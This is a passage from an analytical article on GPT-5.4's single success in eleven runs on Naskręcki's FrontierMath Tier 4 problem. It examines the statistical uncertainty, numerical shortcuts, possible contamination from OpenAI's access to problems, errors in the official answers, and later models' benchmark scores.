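Naskręcki's main theme is the "last-mile problem", in which the model finds the right framework but cannot turn it into a finished calculation. This describes runs 7 and 9 reasonably well, but not runs 2, 8 and 10, which only partly found the first two steps. The median failed run scored 3.5 out of 7 under the marking rule, so a typical failure got about halfway to a solution. His related claim that the runs together covered most of the solution is better supported. The ten failed runs together found four of the seven steps in full, though no run could use what another had found.

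He is probably right that the cancellation was the main bottleneck. Nine runs missed it altogether, compared with five for the counting formula and three for the special class, though each of the three was found in full only once. These counts come from the marks themselves, so the faulty averages do not affect them.

One remedy he proposes is giving the model tools to run code and see the results, but it already had a Python tool that did this. A tool that could check the final answer independently would add something new, though he does not describe one.

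He also calls the model's judgement of its own answers poor, because it expressed doubt in every run. Its doubts therefore couldn't help identify the correct answer. They were still justified in ten of the eleven runs, and a model that was confident every time would have been much more misleading.

### What does one success in eleven mean?

One success in eleven runs is a rate of 9.1%, but with so few runs the model's true chance of success is very uncertain. The Clopper-Pearson method, the standard exact method, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 41%. If the true rate were 0.2%, eleven runs would have only a 2.5% chance of producing any success, and if it were 41%, they would have the same chance of producing one success or none.

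The more familiar textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, gives −8% to 26% here, but a success rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this formula usually understates the uncertainty of AI tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. They consider the exact method too cautious and recommend either the Wilson interval, which is 1.6% to 38% here, or a Bayesian one. If every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, the Bayesian interval is 2.1% to 38%. The exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals all include success rates close to zero and rates above one third.

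Even if the true success rate were one in eleven, another eleven runs would have a 35% chance of all failing. Epoch AI could easily have run the same experiment and had no solution to this problem to announce.

A simple model from Epoch AI treats a problem as a series of steps, each with the same independent chance of success. With seven steps, a 71% chance at each would give an overall success rate of one in eleven. The marks do not fit this model. Five runs found S1 in full, seven found S2, and only one found S3, S5 or S7. If the steps were independent and had these observed rates, about one run in 93,000 would find all seven.

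The successful run therefore probably included an idea that made several steps easier at once, which fits Naskręcki's remark on X about a critical conclusion that enabled the whole solution. Alternatively, whoever marked that run may have graded the individual steps generously because the final answer was right.

The rate of 9.1% is also probably too high because of how this problem came to public attention. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 (xhigh) ten more times on the whole of Tier 4, including about 30 problems that no model had solved before, and Naskręcki's was the only one of those it solved. If the model had only a 0.3% chance per run on each of those 30 problems, it would still have had a 59% chance of solving at least one of them in ten runs, and that problem's success rate would then have appeared to be around 10%.

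Adamczewski and Bloom raise a related concern in *FrontierMath Erdős*, writing that AI solutions to open problems "fall short of a systematic study of AI capabilities". For Naskręcki's problem, at least, the failures are public as well as the success.

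## What does one correct answer show?

GPT-5.4's correct answer is strong evidence that it found a working method, because a very large number is almost impossible to guess. It is harder to establish whether the model could have justified the method, and whether it started without any knowledge of the problem.

### A right number without a proof

Epoch AI grades only the number that the submitted program returns, so a model can earn the point with a method it cannot justify.

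This would be easy in the toy problem about cubics with three distinct roots. A short program finds the totals for p = 5, 7, 11 and 13, which are 12, 40, 180 and 308. The only polynomial of degree three or less that fits all four happens to be the correct formula, (p + 1)(p − 1)(p − 2)/6, which gives 168,300 for p = 101. The solver gets full marks without knowing that the traces cancel or having any reason to trust the pattern beyond p = 13.

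Models have taken this kind of route on Tier 4 from the start. 量子位 reports that they had solved only three of the problems when Epoch AI launched the tier, using assumptions that were correct but not fully justified. Later, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each solved a different problem by Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, a branch of mathematics about counting. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved both. According to Epoch AI, Pantone accepted the solutions as valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

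Pantone also wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, which GPT-6 Astra solved in September 2026. He said that AI systems used to look for numerical shortcuts, but that this solution was quite close to his own. The difference may reflect a change in how the models work, but the earlier shortcuts were in solutions to other problems, and this one may have gone unsolved for so long because no shortcut worked on it.

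GPT-5.4's solution to Naskręcki's problem seems to fall between a pure shortcut and a solution that uses the most advanced theory. By his grading, the model found all seven official steps, which is more than a pure shortcut would need, but it used a summation trick to avoid the most advanced theory. Garry's List quotes him as saying "This isn't a bad hack," so he had evidently considered that it might be one and rejected the idea.

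His verdict carries weight because he read the written solution as well as the answer. He also had little reason to overrate the model, since he designed the problem to defeat such systems. But he has not said whether the "good mathematics" he found in the solution amounts to a complete proof.

Changing the question could show more. After a model solved a Tier 4 problem by Joel Hass, who studies low-dimensional topology and geometry, Hass suggested a different, harder formulation, which GPT-5.2 Pro also solved. In the toy problem, one could require b to be a nonzero square. A solver who understood the symmetry would see at once that the traces no longer have to cancel, while one who had only fitted a polynomial would have to start again and might find that none fits. Neither Naskręcki nor Epoch AI appears to have published a test like this for GPT-5.4.

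In a newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI marks proofs instead of numbers. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that, for each problem, a system must prove or disprove one of 68 conjectures associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. It must write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a correct guess about whether a conjecture is true gets no credit. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. That is far below its 98% on Tier 4, but mathematicians had not solved these conjectures either, so the gap does not mean that its Tier 4 answers lacked proofs.

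### Had OpenAI seen the problem?

OpenAI has 28 of the private problems and their solutions, and a model trained on them might recall an answer instead of working it out. If Naskręcki's problem was among the 20 withheld from OpenAI, as Garry's List reports, OpenAI could not have trained on his solution. Neither Epoch AI nor Naskręcki appears to have confirmed that report.

Epoch AI's published scores give a rough idea of how likely it is that an unsolved problem was one of OpenAI's 28. Before the GPT-5.4 tests, 30 of the 48 problems were unsolved. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems, so at most 10 of the 30 were held out. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved seven of OpenAI's problems, at most one of them for the first time. Models must therefore have solved at least six of OpenAI's problems before, which leaves at most 22 among the 30.

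So OpenAI had between 20 and 22 of the 30 unsolved problems. If Naskręcki's was equally likely to be any of them, the chance that OpenAI had it was 67 to 73%. This estimate is only a starting point, because models have done better on the held-out problems, which makes a newly solved problem somewhat more likely to be one of those. A direct statement from Epoch AI would settle whether OpenAI had the problem, but the claim in Garry's List still needs supporting evidence.

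The same scores give little sign that access has helped OpenAI's models.

| Model | Solved of OpenAI's 28 | Solved of the 20 held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

A model that had memorised solutions should do better on the problems OpenAI had access to, but all three models did worse on them. Epoch AI notes that the difference for GPT-5.4 Pro is not statistically significant, and an exact test gives the same result. If access made no difference and the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap this unusual would occur about 7% of the time. The three models' results are not independent, because related models attempted the same questions.

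The comparison is limited because OpenAI's 28 problems may be harder, in which case the score on them could be lower even if access helped. An average over 28 problems also cannot rule out a leak affecting one of them. Epoch AI has published no such breakdown for GPT-5.4 (xhigh), the system that solved Naskręcki's problem.

For this problem, the eleven runs are better evidence of whether the model had memorised the answer. A model that had memorised it would be unlikely to answer zero twice and submit three guesses each more than 6% too high. In the successful run, GPT-5.4 used a program to calculate the number.

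A weaker kind of help is harder to rule out. Training on the official solution might make the decisive idea slightly more likely to occur to the model, even if it could not recall the solution or the answer. One success in eleven runs is consistent with either this kind of help or the model finding the idea unaided, so the held-out question still matters.

On a different Tier 4 problem, GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have used a 2011 preprint. This broke no rules, because Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, but it changes what a success shows. Recognising that an obscure paper answers a question is a useful research skill, but it is not the same as discovering the result. The case also shows that a problem's author can honestly believe an idea is new and be wrong.

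Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes stricter conditions for the newer benchmark. Models have no internet access, only tools such as a computer algebra system and an offline collection of mathematical papers. Epoch AI expects solutions to enter the training data eventually. It can then exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. This works because the problems, unlike those in Tier 4, were unsolved at the start.

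### Was the official answer right?

Matching the official answer means little if that answer is wrong, and FrontierMath contained many errors. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported faults in two Tier 4 problems. For one problem, its marking program had rejected correct answers, and re-marking credited five models or settings with solving it. The other problem had a faulty statement. Epoch AI corrected it and retested every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only two solved the corrected problem.

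OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to 量子位, and Epoch AI began a larger, independent audit that spring. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. After a review by mathematicians, the figure rose to 42%. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical".

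Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, or 38% in total. Naskręcki's problem could be one of these 19.

GPT-5.4's matching answer is evidence that Naskręcki's official answer was right. The answer is a large whole number, so two different mistakes would almost never produce the same one. If Naskręcki had made a mistake in his 13 pages that changed his answer, GPT-5.4 could have matched it only by making a mistake with the same effect.

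A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that, before any model had solved the problem, the chance of a wrong official answer was 38%, the share of faulty problems in Tier 4. This is too pessimistic, since some of the faults were in the wording. Suppose also that each run has a 1 in 11 chance of matching the official answer if it is correct, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is wrong. The chance of exactly one match in eleven runs would then be 39% if the official answer is right and 1.1% if it is wrong. Seeing exactly one match would therefore lower the probability of a wrong official answer from 38% to under 2%.

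The result depends on how easy it is to make the same mistake. If the chance of matching a wrong answer is 1 in 100, the probability falls only to about 14%. Some mistakes are easy for anyone to make. In the toy problem, an author and a solver could both forget the points at infinity and get the same total, which would be too low. Agreement would also be much weaker evidence if the model had learned the official answer in training, so the doubt about OpenAI's access matters here too.

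Disagreement with the expected answer can be just as informative when several solvers give the same answer as each other. In January, Epoch AI discovered an error in the statement of one of its public sample problems, labelled PLD1. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, giving 281,718,171,540, but Epoch AI had meant to ask a different question. If some of the five wrong programs for Naskręcki's problem returned the same number, that would be a similar warning, but he has not disclosed their outputs.

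The match is less informative about the wording of Naskręcki's problem, which Epoch AI might have corrected in June without changing his number.

### Was it luck?

A model might get the right number by luck, without a real method, or it might by luck find a real method that it would rarely find again.

The first kind is very unlikely. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 1,000 more times across ten unsolved problems, and every run failed. If the model's average success rate on those problems had been above about 0.3% per run, there would have been at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. These were not Tier 4 problems, but Epoch AI designed both sets to resist guessing.

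Naskręcki acknowledged on X that the ten failures showed how fragile the reasoning of language models still was, and that solving a highly complicated problem might mark the frontier of progress, "not a core capability of every run of the model". But he also called such successes "early birds", which in his experience indicate a radical change in quality in the models that follow.

The scores since then support him. The table shows how five leading models did on Tier 4.

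| Model | Date | Private problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 2025 | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 36 of 41 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 40 of 41 | 98% |

The last two models attempted the corrected problems, and Epoch AI found that all scores were higher on the new version. Part of the jump after March therefore comes from the corrections, because no model could earn a point on a problem whose official answer was wrong. But the corrections cannot explain all of it. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all seven of the removed problems and solved all 12 corrected ones in addition to its original 18, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%, still well below the two later models.

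GPT-6 Astra's score is more informative than Epoch AI's declaration that Tier 4 is saturated, because a problem can count towards saturation even if a model solves it as rarely as GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's. However, OpenAI reports the model's best result across its reasoning settings. The other models in OpenAI's comparison scored lower, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%.

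GPT-6 Astra also leads on other mathematics tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's scale, which combines many mathematics benchmarks. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI described the moment as "end of one era, start of another" in a remark that OpenAI published with the model. Pantone said he found it hard to be surprised after so many AI results in mathematics.

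These results suggest that GPT-5.4's success was an early sign of a real ability, but they do not make GPT-5.4 more reliable. Even if a later model solved the problem every time, GPT-5.4 could still fail ten times out of eleven.

Neither Epoch AI nor Naskręcki appears to have published a later result specifically for his problem. If the problem is still among the 41 private ones, GPT-6 Astra very probably solved it, since the model missed only one of them. If Epoch AI removed the problem in June, the later scores don't cover it.
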